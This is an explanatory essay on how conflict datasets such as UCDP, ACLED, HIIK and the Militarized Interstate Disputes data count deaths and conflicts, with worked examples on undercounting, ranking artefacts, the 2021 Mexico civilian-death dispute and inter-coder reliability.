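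When reporting is very limited but credible sources confirm that a conflict caused at least 25 deaths in the year, coders can add a summary event for the deaths missing from the individual events. The table of coding practices in Vesco and colleagues' preprint lists 84 of these summary events, apparently with a best estimate of 25 minus the deaths already recorded. A total of exactly 25 can therefore mean that the true number is unknown but at least 25.

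UCDP puts other conflicts on a list of unclear cases if they probably meet all the criteria but it lacks information on one of them, whether the number of deaths, the stated incompatibility, or how organised the group was. A conflict that clearly fails one criterion is left off this list too. The list is useful because it separates conflicts whose status is unknown from those that do not qualify, while the headline count omits both.

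When coders have exhausted the sources, they can ask regional experts. They also discuss inconsistencies with project managers at least once a week, and the managers and the program's directors make the final decision on what enters the data. Vesco and colleagues say the meetings and training increase inter-coder reliability. That is likely, but neither the codebook nor the preprint reports an agreement rate.

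### What the coders think of their own figures

UCDP acknowledges that its counts are low. The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) says the true toll may exceed even the high estimate but is "very unlikely" to be below the best one. Vesco and colleagues tried to find out how low the counts are by asking the people who produce them. The study is not independent of UCDP, since Högbladh co-wrote it, but outsiders would not know how many actual deaths a recorded 3 or 24 usually represents.

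Fifteen coders, most of the team, first attended a workshop where they discussed what makes reports unreliable, learned the basics of probability distributions and tried out a draft questionnaire. Most had two to five years' experience, though three had more than ten and two had less than one. Thirteen coders then completed the survey in May and June 2023. The researchers wanted to see how much the answers varied, so they told the coders not to consult colleagues.

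The questionnaire asked about events for which UCDP had recorded 0, 1, 2, 3, 13, 20, 24, 40, 47, 100, 101, 200, 201, 1,000, 1,001, 2,000, 2,001, 10,000 or 100,000 deaths. Many of these numbers come directly from the vague number translator. For each number, coders rated how likely the true death toll was to fall in each of several ranges, from extremely unlikely (0 to 10%) to extremely likely (90 to 100%). They did this for all three types of violence, and for countries with good and bad information. The researchers then rescaled each coder's answers to add up to 100%.

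The preprint prints one coder's answers for an event with 13 recorded deaths, in a state-based conflict with good information.

| True number of deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | 2% |
| 4 to 12 | 12% |
| Exactly 13 | 64% |
| 14 to 24 | 19% |
| 25 to 50 | 1.5% |
| More than 50 | 1% |

This coder thought the recorded number was probably right and, if wrong, somewhat more likely to be too low than too high. The coder also gave a 2.5% chance that the event had killed at least 25 people, enough to count as an armed conflict by itself. The 15% chance of fewer than 13 deaths seems high compared with the codebook's "very unlikely", but the codebook describes totals for a whole year, in which errors can offset one another, so the two do not strictly conflict.

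### From thirteen answers to a model

The researchers wanted a distribution for any recorded number, including those they had not asked about. They first fitted curves to each coder's answers for each number. The best fit combined a spike at the recorded number with a Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve whose tail is longer on the high side. The average of such a mixture is

mean = *w* × *y* + (1 − *w*) × (*μ* + 0.577*β*)

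where *y* is the recorded number, *w* is the weight on the spike, and *μ* and *β* set the position and spread of the Gumbel curve. In a second step, the researchers used regression to predict *w*, *μ* and *β* from the recorded number, with adjustments for the translator's special values.

To test the model, they left out one coder at a time, fitted it to the others and compared its predictions with the missing coder's answers. They scored each prediction by adding up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the coder's own across all the ranges. The score runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 2, for no overlap. For state-based conflict, the chosen model's median score was 0.63, so its prediction typically put about 31% of the probability in the wrong ranges.

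That score is the closest the preprint comes to showing how far the coders differed from one another. It mixes their disagreement with the model's imprecision, and the researchers say they did not assess inter-coder reliability. They also say some of the uncertainty may come from differences in the coders' experience or attitude to risk. The survey asked about the true number of deaths rather than the number to code, so thirteen people who would all enter 13 deaths for the same report could still give different answers.

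On average, the coders thought UCDP undercounts deaths most in small events. Estimated under-reporting in the preprint is around 100% for an event with one recorded death, meaning that the average of the plausible values is about twice the recorded one. The figure falls to around 30% for an event with 100 recorded deaths, and above about 23,000 the coders thought the counts were slightly too high. The study appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), *The underreported death toll of wars*. The published abstract gives no percentages but keeps the main finding and refers to UCDP's "intrinsic tendency to under-estimate fatalities".

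The adjustments for special values mostly lowered the model's estimates. Coders thought "dozens" was often a media exaggeration, so the model's estimate is slightly below 24 deaths when UCDP has recorded 24. The result for 3 is harder to understand because, according to the preprint, coders know that a recorded 3 often means "3 or more", yet the model raises 3 by less than it raises 4. The adjustment for 3 is only weakly significant, so it may be due to chance in a small survey.

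### A year with 24 recorded deaths

Suppose UCDP has recorded 24 deaths in a dyad in one year, one short of the threshold for an armed conflict. We can use the preprint's published coefficients to calculate how many deaths the coders would expect, on average, to have actually occurred. The result depends heavily on how the recorded deaths are spread over events.

| Recorded events | Expected deaths per event | Expected deaths in the year |
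|---|---|---|
| 24 events with 1 death each | 2.2 | 52 |
| 6 events with 4 deaths each | 6.6 | 39 |
| 2 events with 12 deaths each | 17.8 | 36 |
| 1 event with 24 deaths | 23.3 | 23 |

This calculation assumes that the coders' beliefs are correct on average, that the model holds for this conflict, and that every event was recorded. The last assumption favors UCDP, because the survey was not designed to measure unreported events.

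With 24 small events, the expected toll is more than twice the threshold. If the errors in the 24 reports are independent, the chance under the model that the true toll was below 25 is well under 1%. But the errors may not be independent, because a government that keeps journalists out of a province affects every report from it. In the extreme case, where the 24 reports are either all accurate or all too low by the same amount, the chance that the true toll reached 25 is about even. For the single event with 24 reported deaths, that chance is roughly one in six. Under UCDP's rule, all of these years count as years without an armed conflict.

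The same pattern appears in real wars. For Syria from 2020 to 2022, the model's estimate of deaths was almost 60% above UCDP's total. For Ethiopia it was close to UCDP's total, but with a much wider range. Coders considered Syria better reported than Ethiopia. Syria's deaths were spread over many small events, while a single entry accounts for about 75,000 of Ethiopia's.

### The case for a cautious rule, and its price

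A fixed, conservative rule has advantages. Warring parties tend to understate their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's, so a program that accepted every plausible claim would repeat propaganda. Requiring some verification for each death makes false alarms less likely but leads to more misses. Keeping the rule unchanged also lets researchers compare 2025 with 1975. Högbladh says the event data are meant for comparing patterns across conflicts, not for giving the most complete picture of any one of them.

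However, comparison works best when the undercount is about the same everywhere, and the coders expect it to be worse in mountainous areas and where the press is not free. Vesco and colleagues cite the political scientist Nils Weidmann's finding that international news covered only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in Afghanistan in 2008. UCDP also uses local sources, so its coverage should be better, but it is still most likely to miss remote conflicts made up of small clashes. A study that links mountains to civil war, or press freedom to peace, could pick up some of this bias along with the real effect. UCDP also acknowledges that its figures for cartel fighting in Mexico are very low because coders often cannot identify the killers.

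Once a dyad reaches 25 deaths in any year, the event dataset also includes its events from quieter years, so users can apply a different threshold. But a dyad that stays at 20 deaths a year for a decade never qualifies, so the dataset leaves out all 200 deaths.

It would be better to keep the threshold and publish the uncertainty about death counts alongside it. Lowering the threshold would be a mistake, because it would only move the boundary cases to a new number and break the data series. Vesco and colleagues have released software that draws plausible death tolls for any UCDP event, which a user could use to estimate the chance that a conflict with 24 recorded deaths actually reached 25. The estimate would be rough, since it would rest on only thirteen coders, but it would be more informative than no estimate.

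### Counting the conflicts of 2025

UCDP and HIIK both publish global totals for 2025, and their headline figures are far apart.

| | UCDP | HIIK |
|---|---|---|
| **Headline total** | 65 | 359 |
| **Non-violent conflicts in that total** | 0 | 138 |
| **Violent conflicts in that total** | 65 | 221 |
| **Wars** | 13 | 28 |

UCDP's count of 65 conflicts is the highest since its series began in 1946, and Uppsala University reports that the 13 wars are the most since 1992. Much of the gap between the UCDP and HIIK totals comes from the non-violent conflicts that HIIK includes. HIIK also includes conflicts between non-state groups, which UCDP counts separately. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives 75 of these for 2025. Adding them brings UCDP's total to 140, still 81 fewer than HIIK's count of violent conflicts.

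Much of the remaining difference is probably because HIIK sets no minimum number of deaths, so a clash that kills three people can count as a violent crisis. One-sided violence adds to the difference, because UCDP leaves those deaths out of both the 65 conflicts and the 75, while HIIK can include attacks on civilians in the conflict to which they belong. Rustad reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, up from 14,200 the year before.

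The gap between HIIK's and UCDP's war counts has other causes, since HIIK can assign its top level because of displacement or one very violent month. HIIK classed the conflict in Ituri as a war, although it counted little more than a third of the deaths that UCDP requires for one.

The two institutes also divide violence into separate conflicts differently. UCDP's 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, because it counts each territorial dispute separately. In 2023 it listed six conflicts in Myanmar, one over government and five over territory. Merging HIIK's five wars in Myanmar into one would reduce HIIK's total for 2025 by four without changing any death estimates.

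## Mexico in 2021: why ACLED and Uppsala gave different pictures

In 2023 Clionadh Raleigh, who created ACLED, published a comparison of four conflict datasets with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke. Their introduction cited Mexico in 2021, where ACLED had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP, they wrote, only 28. UCDP's director, Öberg, replied that this figure misrepresented his program's data. UCDP had recorded more than twice as many deaths in Mexico as ACLED. The two teams differed mainly over what to record when no source says who a victim was.

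### Events instead of wars

ACLED's basic unit is the event, such as a clash, an attack or a protest, in one place on one day. Under its codebook, five days of fighting in a town count as five events. ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths, so its data also cover abductions, peaceful protests and some non-violent developments such as peace talks. It has no category for a war or a campaign, so its coders don't have to decide whether Myanmar has one war or five. Users who want to count wars have to group the events themselves, and two users can get different totals from the same events.

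Coders also have to decide what belongs to a single event. If aircraft bomb a town during a ground battle, they record only one battle. If civilians die in the crossfire, they add those deaths to the battle's toll and do not mark the event as targeting civilians. But if militants fight the police and then abduct villagers, they record two events. The number of events therefore depends partly on how clearly reporters separate one incident from the next.

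Like UCDP, ACLED converts vague wording into fixed numbers, but it uses different ones.

| Wording in the source | Deaths in ACLED | Deaths in UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | 3 or 10, depending on the scale of the attack | 3 |
| "dozens" | 12 | 24 |
| "hundreds" | 100 | 200 |

The same article can add twice as many deaths to one dataset as to the other. When reports conflict, ACLED enters the lowest figure until it finds better evidence, while UCDP's coders choose the source they trust most. ACLED warns that death counts are typically "the most biased and least accurate component of conflict reporting", which is one reason it does not grade countries by deaths alone.

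### How the Conflict Index sets a level

ACLED grades countries in its yearly Conflict Index. ACLED's *About the Conflict Index* lists four indicators.

| Indicator | What ACLED measures over 12 months |
|---|---|
| **Deadliness** | Reported deaths from political violence |
| **Danger** | Violent events that target civilians |
| **Diffusion** | Share of the country's 10 km by 10 km squares with at least ten violent events, leaving out squares with fewer than 100 residents |
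| **Fragmentation** | Number of active rebel groups and militias |

ACLED ranks every country on each of four indicators, then orders the countries by their average rank. It calls the top 10 "extreme", the next 20 "high", the next 20 "turbulent" and the rest "low/inactive".

A ranking does not show how far apart countries are. In 2022 ACLED recorded over 28,000 deaths in Ukraine, 19,000 in Myanmar, 7,700 in Mexico and 6,700 in Yemen. Ukraine ranked one place above Myanmar with about 9,000 more deaths, while Mexico ranked one place above Yemen with about 1,000 more.

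A country's level also depends on what happens elsewhere, because the boundary between high and turbulent lies between 30th and 31st place. If the Philippines ranked 30th and a civil war moved another country above it, the Philippines would drop to 31st and become turbulent, although nothing had changed in the Philippines.

Averaging ranks can also make two countries swap places because of a change in a third. Suppose country A is 30th overall and country B is 31st. Attacks on civilians then increase and spread in a third country, which moves between them in the danger and diffusion rankings but stays behind both overall. This can move B ahead of A.

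| | Deadliness | Danger | Diffusion | Fragmentation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, before** | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30.00 |
| **B, before** | 26 | 35 | 28 | 32 | 30.25 |
| **A, after** | 20 | 41 | 31 | 30 | 30.50 |
| **B, after** | 26 | 35 | 28 | 32 | 30.25 |

B is now 30th and high, and A is 31st and turbulent, though the violence in both is exactly what it was.

The number of conflicts that reach UCDP's threshold of 1,000 deaths could range from none in a peaceful year to fifty in a terrible one. ACLED will always have ten extreme countries, even if violence halves or doubles everywhere. A ranking is probably more useful to an aid agency that can afford to work in ten countries, but it is a poor tool for judging whether a particular country, or the world, has become dangerous. ACLED's descriptions of countries as improving or worsening have the same weakness, because they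 compare each country's position with its position in earlier years.

### What changed after 2023

In the first version of the index, which ACLED launched in January 2023, each indicator had a threshold, and a country's level was the number of thresholds it met. ACLED's *Conflict Index Results* (2023) lists seven countries, including Mexico, that met all four and were therefore rated extreme. Twelve, including the Philippines and Ukraine, met three and were rated high. Ukraine had more violent events and more deaths in 2022 than any other country, but it missed one threshold, probably fragmentation, because two state armies were doing most of the fighting.

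Most of those thresholds were also relative. To count as deadly, a country needed more deaths than the average country. ACLED recorded about 145,500 deaths in 2022 across 165 countries and territories with political violence. If ACLED averaged over all of them, the threshold was about 880 deaths, but it would have been about 710 without the deaths in Ukraine. So a country with 800 deaths would have missed the threshold only because of the war there.

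ACLED has since changed what it measures as well as how it sets the level. The danger indicator used to be a rate per 100,000 people and is now a count of events, so populous countries are more likely to rank high. ACLED used to measure diffusion as the share of provinces with at least 1.5 events a week, and now uses the grid of small squares. A country rated "high" both in 2023 and today has therefore not necessarily stayed the same.

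A weekly version of the index gives each country a score as well. ACLED takes the square root of each indicator, raises it to a weight, and adds up the four results:

score = Σ (√*x*ᵢ)^*w*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of an indicator and *w*ᵢ its weight, which is slightly larger for deadliness and danger because they change most from week to week. The score has a minimum of 0 and no maximum. If the values are raw counts, one country's score does not have to fall when another's rises, so the score is a better basis for a fixed threshold than a rank.

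Mexico has stayed near the top under both sets of rules. ACLED called it the second most dangerous country for civilians in 2024. *Mexico, Most Dangerous Non-warring Country in 2025*, Schools for Chiapas' repost of a news story about the 2025 index, lists it among the ten most violent countries, with 8,070 violent incidents in a year. The headline's "non-warring" label has no basis in ACLED's event data, which have no category for war.

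### When a gang killing counts as political

ACLED covers political violence but not ordinary crime, so it has to decide whether cartel violence counts as political. Its answer depends on the country. ACLED's *Gang Violence* describes a test with eight indicators, which ACLED has applied to 51 countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean. Two have numerical cut-offs: at least 10% of violence involving gangs as the perpetrators, and a five-year average murder rate of at least 20 per 100,000 people. Most of the others, such as whether gangs control large cities or have links to politicians, depend on researchers' judgement. If a country meets five of the eight, ACLED treats its gang violence in general as political.

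Mexico meets all eight criteria. ACLED calls Puerto Rico a "border case", with a murder rate close to the cut-off and no clear gang control of territory. ACLED included it because of links between gangs and politicians, public acts of violence, and gangs' large share of the violence. Puerto Rico then appeared in the lowest of the four levels in the January 2023 index. It probably would not have been there if ACLED had left out its gangs.

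A single indicator can therefore add or remove most of a country's gang killings in the data at once. In countries that fail the test, ACLED still records attacks on politicians, journalists and other political targets, and some violence by large transnational cartels, but leaves out other gang killings. It added Venezuela's gang violence in 2022 and Ecuador's in 2025. Anyone who sees a sudden rise in either country's figures needs to check whether ACLED also coded the earlier years.

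UCDP records cartel wars as non-state conflicts, whether or not the cartels have political aims, so its headline number of armed conflicts does not include them. That leaves out many deaths. UCDP recorded more deaths in Mexico alone in 2021 than the roughly 14,500 that Uppsala University reports for all the world's non-state conflicts in 2025.

### The figures of 6,739 and 28

Raleigh, Kishi and Linke took the figure of 28 from UCDP's category of one-sided violence. That category excludes civilians who die in other ways, for example in a shoot-out between cartels. According to Öberg, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico in 2021. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the other 18,000 or more as "unknown".

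The three researchers also gave the 28 deaths as 0.15% of all the violent deaths that UCDP recorded in Mexico. That percentage implies a total of nearly 19,000, so they had divided the deaths in a single UCDP category by UCDP's full total. A reader would naturally conclude that UCDP considered more than 99% of the dead to be combatants, but UCDP had made no such judgement about nearly all of them.

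The comparison did match two similar categories. ACLED's 6,739 is also a count of deaths in attacks on civilians, and it very likely excludes people killed in crossfire, because ACLED's coders add those deaths to the toll of the battle. The mistake was to present UCDP's category as its count of all civilian deaths.

Correcting that mistake raises UCDP's figure from 28 to 110, which is still 6,629 below ACLED's. The deaths that UCDP marked as unknown account for the rest of the difference.

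### Unknown killers and unknown victims

In Mexico, news reports often leave out who did the killing. ACLED (2023) recorded at least 52 attacks on Mexican journalists in 2019, most of them by criminal organisations, and suggests that reporters avoid naming culprits for their own safety. Its coders work through a series of possibilities:

1. If the source names a group, they enter that group.
2. If the source mentions a gang, or the killing bears the marks of one (a message left with the body, a public hanging, a decapitation, a drive-by shooting), they enter "Unidentified Gang".
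3. If there were several attackers with firearms or explosives, or the victim was a political figure, they enter "Unidentified Armed Group".
4. Otherwise they leave the killing out.

ACLED's guide includes the example of a man found hanging with his hands tied in Mexico City in February 2019. The hanging suggests a gang, so ACLED counts the death even though nobody knows which gang was responsible. It would leave out a report that says only that someone had found a man's bones. If a report does not say how many attackers there were and has no other sign of a gang, coders assume there was only one attacker and leave the killing out as a possible personal dispute. Hitmen often work alone, so this rule must exclude some cartel murders.

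Coders also have to classify the victim. ACLED treats anyone a source describes as a gang member as armed at all times, so that person does not count as a civilian. In doubtful cases, under the codebook, killing someone who is unarmed and unable to fight back counts as violence against civilians. So a man shot by gunmen on a street corner usually counts as a civilian unless a source links him to a gang.

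UCDP's coders do not make that assumption. If they can connect a death to a conflict between two cartels but cannot tell whether the victim belonged to either, they count the death and record the victim as unknown. They may have to leave out a death only if they cannot tell which conflict it belongs to.

These rules explain how ACLED could report far more civilian deaths than UCDP from a much smaller total. ACLED's 6,739 civilian deaths were 81% of its total, which implies a total of about 8,320. Its coders leave out many killings because there is too little information about the attackers, and assign most of the remaining victims to a side. UCDP counts more deaths but assigns almost none of them to a side.

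Both choices have drawbacks. Some of ACLED's civilians were probably cartel members whom no reporter had identified. UCDP avoids that error, but its data for 2021 are compatible with anywhere from 110 to more than 18,000 civilian deaths. ACLED's figure falls inside that range, so the two datasets do not contradict each other on this point. But UCDP's data cannot be used to answer the question Raleigh and her colleagues were asking, and a reader who takes 110 as an estimate will be badly misled.

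The Uppsala team's later paper, *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues 2025), discusses at more length how poor information makes the ratio of civilian to combatant deaths uncertain. Davies and colleagues consider this problem especially acute for organised crime, where the distinction between civilians and combatants is often blurred. A teenager whom a cartel pays to watch a road is hard to classify even when everything about him is known.

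### Rules, sources and errors

Raleigh, Kishi and Linke argued more broadly that UCDP prioritizes fixed definitions, while ACLED tries to capture violence as it changes. They thought UCDP therefore misses newer kinds of armed group, and that it relies too heavily on international media and news aggregators. Öberg replied that a measure cannot show a trend if its definitions change.

Öberg and Yilmaz (2025), in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, re-examined the cases in the original article and concluded that neither sources nor inclusion thresholds account for most of the differences. They put more weight on auxiliary coding rules, standards for judging sources, and misstatements about UCDP in the original article. Both take UCDP's side in the argument, but for Mexico their conclusion fits the published rules well. A 25-death threshold can only lower a total, so it cannot explain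 why UCDP's total was higher.

The argument that different sources explain the gap is weaker than Raleigh and her colleagues suggested, though it is hard to dismiss completely. For Mexico, ACLED's staff review about 60 sources every week and another 13 less often. National outlets report about two-thirds of events, but local outlets report more than 80% in Colima and Baja California. Öberg says UCDP finds events in more than a thousand sources worldwide each year, and he names a Tijuana newspaper and *Borderland Beat* among those it has used most. Both teams evidently read the local press. To find out how much the remaining differences in sources matter, someone would have to give both teams the same articles and compare the results.

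Öberg also questions whether ACLED's sources are good enough for its own purposes. He cites a study by Mihai Croicu and Kristine Eck, who compared ACLED's data on Darfur with the records of peacekeepers there. For troop movements, they found no overlap. News outlets are much less likely to report such non-violent events than killings, so this finding is weak evidence about ACLED's count of deaths in Mexico.

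Other examples in the exchange have different causes. Raleigh and her colleagues wrote that UCDP had no record of the Pokot militia in Kenya. According to Öberg, UCDP had recorded nine conflicts between the Pokot and other ethnic groups from 1997 to 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED recorded. Anyone can check this on UCDP's website, and if Öberg is right, Raleigh and her colleagues made a plain error. In the Philippines, the totals differ largely because ACLED includes killings in the government's campaign against drugs that fall outside UCDP's categories, so they could differ even if both teams recorded every death correctly by their own definitions.

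Öberg's strongest counterexample is Ethiopia. UCDP recorded more than 162,000 deaths there in 2022, more than ACLED recorded worldwide. ACLED's first Conflict Index rated Ethiopia as moderate, two levels below Mexico. One of ACLED's rules probably explains part of this. If a report gives only a death toll for a whole country, ACLED leaves it out until its researchers can break it down into specific events. UCDP accepts some very large summary entries, including one of about 75,000 deaths in Ethiopia. ACLED's rule keeps its data detailed enough to map, but it can hide a very deadly war when journalists cannot reach the fighting.

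The error in the original article accounts for only about 1% of the gap in civilian deaths for Mexico. Most of the rest comes from how ACLED and Uppsala treat unidentified victims. Their use of different sources may also have contributed, but no one has measured by how much.

### The right to criticise

In September 2023, Öberg sent his response to the journal that had published the comparison. By his account, Raleigh and her co-authors wrote a reply, and the journal sent both texts to two reviewers, who both recommended publishing his response. One said the original article should never have appeared. The editor declined, saying the response did not challenge the article's core premises or conclusion. Öberg published it through UCDP in 2025, and his article with Yilmaz came out in another journal that July.

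Öberg's original submission also criticised ACLED's terms of use. At the time, anyone who downloaded the data had to agree not to use them in a way that might "harm, target, oppress, or defame ACLED", or that damaged its legitimate interests. He argued that this put ACLED outside science, because a researcher who found a serious fault in the data could not safely publish it. He refused to sign, so he calculated ACLED's total for Mexico from a percentage in the article he was criticising instead of taking the exact number from the data.

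He also says that ACLED had enforced these terms by making authors write corrections that satisfied it. His example is Sophia Dawkins's article *The problem of the missing dead*, which the *Journal of Peace Research* published in 2021 and followed with a corrigendum in 2022. A corrigendum alone does not show that anyone suppressed criticism. If the article had described ACLED's data wrongly, ACLED was entitled to ask for a correction, and Öberg wanted much the same for UCDP. But Öberg had to persuade a journal, while ACLED could also point to a contract. ACLED softened the wording of its terms in October 2023, and Öberg dropped this part of his critique from the published version.

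ACLED's old terms of use were a bad idea even if it rarely invoked them. Outsiders find errors in a dataset by comparing it with others, and publishing those errors will sometimes damage the producer's reputation. Raleigh and her colleagues didn't need Uppsala's permission to publish their criticism of UCDP.

### Mexico's objection in 2017

The Mexican government had objected to an earlier ranking. In May 2017 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, ranked Mexico as the second-deadliest conflict of 2016, after Syria, with about 23,000 deaths. That was close to the official number of murder victims nationwide, which suggests it included many killings unconnected with the cartels. ACLED's rules would have excluded a large share of those killings.

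The government questioned the source of the numbers and the method. It also argued that neither the existence of criminal groups nor the use of soldiers to restore order amounts to an armed conflict. A better count could settle the dispute about the numbers, but not the one about what "conflict" means. In June IISS acknowledged a methodological flaw in its estimate of conflict deaths and said it would revise the figure. It did not withdraw its description of Mexico's violence as an armed conflict, and it expected Mexico to remain among the ten most lethal conflicts.

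## Conflict data that were coded twice

ACLED and UCDP follow different rules, so comparing their totals for Mexico reveals little about how consistently either team applies its own. Testing that requires two people to code the same material separately, and few large conflict datasets come with published results from such tests. Two projects offer better evidence. Pairs of coders read many of the same reports for a dataset on UN peacekeeping, and three critics spent five years rechecking the cases in a list of disputes between states since 1816.

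### Two readers for the same report

In 2011 the political scientists Andrea Ruggeri, Theodora-Ismene Gizelis and Han Dorussen tested the coding of their own data on UN peacekeeping. Their coders looked for events that concerned how the host country was governed, and recorded whether each met with conflict or cooperation.

Coders could record conflict only if it was a direct response to the event and explicitly targeted the people governing or a public good. Worsening security in the area was not enough, even though it would probably affect how the country was governed. A militia's attack on a voter registration office would presumably qualify, but a battle in the next district would not, even if it kept voters at home.

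In the project's second stage, the share of reports that two people coded varied widely by country.

| Country | Reports coded twice |
|---|---|
| **Central African Republic** | 100% |
| **Angola** | 93% |
| **Burundi** | 28% |
| **Democratic Republic of Congo** | 24% |

About three-quarters of the reports on Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo had only one reader. A high agreement rate for Angola would be evidence of reliable coding for those countries only if their reports were about as hard to code as Angola's.

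The researchers then separated "good" coders from "bad" ones and compared the statistical results. The good coders' data left less unexplained variation. They also largely reproduced the findings of a 2008 article by Dorussen and Gizelis, a claim the researchers made only for the good coders. This match is weaker confirmation than a match with independent data would be, because the 2008 article used data from the same project. Still, it shows that readers of the 2008 article had reason to ask who had coded its data.

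Coders also have to decide whether a report contains an event at all. Suppose one coder finds 100 events in a pile of reports and another finds 80, with 70 in common, and they give the same values to 63 of those 70. Their agreement is 90% if we count only the shared events, but 57% if we count all 110 events that at least one of them found. Öberg notes that coders' sampling errors may make it even harder to collect data on small events such as protests.

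### Errors that do not cancel out

Ruggeri and his colleagues argued that poor coding can bias findings as well as make them less precise. Researchers often treat low reliability as a minor problem because they assume that coders' mistakes are random and so don't push results in any direction.

Suppose 40% of events in large peacekeeping missions involve conflict, compared with 20% in small ones, and a researcher wants to measure that difference of 20 percentage points.

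| Who codes what | Large missions | Small missions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody makes mistakes** | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| **All coders get 10% of events wrong at random** | 42% | 26% | 16 points |
| **A coder who misses half of all conflict handles the small missions** | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| **The same coder handles the large missions** | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Even purely random mistakes shrink the difference. If *a* is the rate of false alarms and *m* the rate of misses, then

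recorded share = *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*) × true share

If both error rates are 10%, the recorded difference is 0.8 times the true one, so a true difference of 20 points is recorded as 16. Coding more reports would make the estimate of 16 more precise but would not bring it closer to 20.

Double coding makes this kind of error fairly easy to correct. If two coders each get 10% of yes-or-no entries wrong, independently of each other, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. A researcher who sees 82% agreement can therefore calculate the error rate and divide the recorded difference by 0.8. The method fails if the coders tend to make the same mistakes, because they will then agree more often and the estimated error rate will be too low.

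The last two rows of the table are more worrying, because one coder's habit looks like a fact about peacekeeping. In one row it exaggerates the effect of a mission's size by half, and in the other it hides the effect completely. Correcting these results would require an error rate for each coder, not just an average for the whole team.

Assigning reports to coders at random would prevent most of this, because each coder's mistakes would then be spread across large and small missions. But someone who knows a country and reads its languages will usually code its news better, so many projects have good reason to give each country to a specialist. In those projects, a measured difference between two countries may be partly due to differences in how their specialists code.

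### Rechecking two centuries of disputes

The Militarized Interstate Disputes data, from the Correlates of War project, cover threats, displays and uses of military force between states. Each dispute has a hostility level: no military action (1), threat of force (2), display of force (3), use of force (4) or war (5). Many studies of why states fight rely on these data.

Gibler, Miller and Little tried to replicate the original coding and published the results in 2016 in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*. They recommended dropping 251 disputes, just over 10% of the list, because they could find no military incident or because the data already included the dispute elsewhere. They linked 75 disputes to other cases and could not identify 19 in the historical record. Among the disputes they kept, they recommended major changes to 234 and minor changes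 to 1,009, which together make up about half the original list.

Their later version, *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, removes 373 disputes, almost 15% of the data, and makes major changes to another 34%. In all, it alters more than 72% of the data. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because the later version starts from a newer release of the original data and has a longer list of what counts as a major change. In 2016 the examples were the year, the number of deaths and the participants. The newer list adds hostility levels, outcomes, settlements and whether the other side responded with military action. Neither total shows how many disputes had the wrong hostility level.

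### Whether a dispute existed

The 373 removals concern whether an entry should count as a separate dispute. In some cases, the critics found no incident that met the project's rules. In others, they accepted that something had happened but considered it part of another dispute. Merging these overlapping entries lowers the number of disputes.

Some of these cases depend on a diplomatic protest. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for Protest-Dependent Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2014*, describe a clause in the original rules that admits some actions by a state against private citizens. If a navy seizes a foreign fishing boat, for example, the incident can count as a dispute between two states only if the crew's government protests. Gibler and Miller exclude these cases from their main dataset but publish them separately, so users can put them back in. This seems a sensible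 way to handle a disagreement about definitions, since more research into the incidents would not settle it.

### Which level a dispute reached

Other disagreements are about how hostile a dispute became, and some of these were simple inconsistencies. According to the correction history in Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, the team changed the hostility level in seven cases in 2013 to match the most serious action already on record. A script can find errors like these without anyone rereading a source.

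Several uses of force, each at level 4, can also together make a dispute a war, which is level 5. The project's data on pairs of states missed some of these wars because they took the level from single incidents, and the team corrected the data in 2007. Someone who recoded each incident correctly could still put the dispute a level too low.

The ranking of actions can also be challenged. Under the project's rules, a declaration of war counts as a use of force, and only actual war and the use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons rank higher. Charles Gochman and Zeev Maoz conceded in 1984 that a declaration might look more like a threat, but defended the ranking by citing scaling studies and expert judgement. Their defence makes sense if the scale measures how serious a dispute is, but less so if it measures what armed forces do, because a government can declare war without moving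 any troops. A coder who took the second view would code a declaration with no fighting as a threat (level 2) instead of a use of force (level 4).

Errors in these details can also change which disputes researchers study. Many studies need one entry for each pair of states in each year. When several disputes between two states began in the same year, as three did between France and Italy in 1860, the critics' version keeps the one with the most deaths, breaking ties by the highest hostility level and then the longest duration. A wrong death toll for one dispute can therefore remove another from the analysis.

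### The project's reply

Glenn Palmer, Vito D'Orazio, Michael Kenwick and Roseanne McManus replied for the project in *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), agreeing with about 76% of the recommended drops and merges. That is a large concession, but it does not measure inter-coder agreement as kappa does, because Palmer's team knew the critics' conclusions before judging each case and had its own work to defend. The figure also covers only whether disputes belong on the list as separate entries, not how often the two teams would have chosen the same hostility level.

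By 2007 the project had already investigated other scholars' reports on nearly 150 disputes and changed 74 of them. It attributed most of the remaining reports to misreadings of its rules. It accepted a larger share of the drops and merges that Gibler and his colleagues proposed, perhaps because they had spent years applying those rules to the whole list.

The two sides still disagreed more about whether the errors mattered. Gibler and colleagues thought their corrections should not change what researchers believe about why disputes begin. But when they repeated three recent studies of how disputes escalate, how long they last and whether the other state responds in kind, the estimates changed substantially, and some conclusions reversed.

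The difference may come from what each kind of study compares. Studies of how disputes begin compare the few pairs of states that had a dispute with the many that did not, so removing one dispute in ten may not change the overall pattern. Studies of escalation usually look only at the disputes themselves, so a wrong death toll or a missing participant has more influence.

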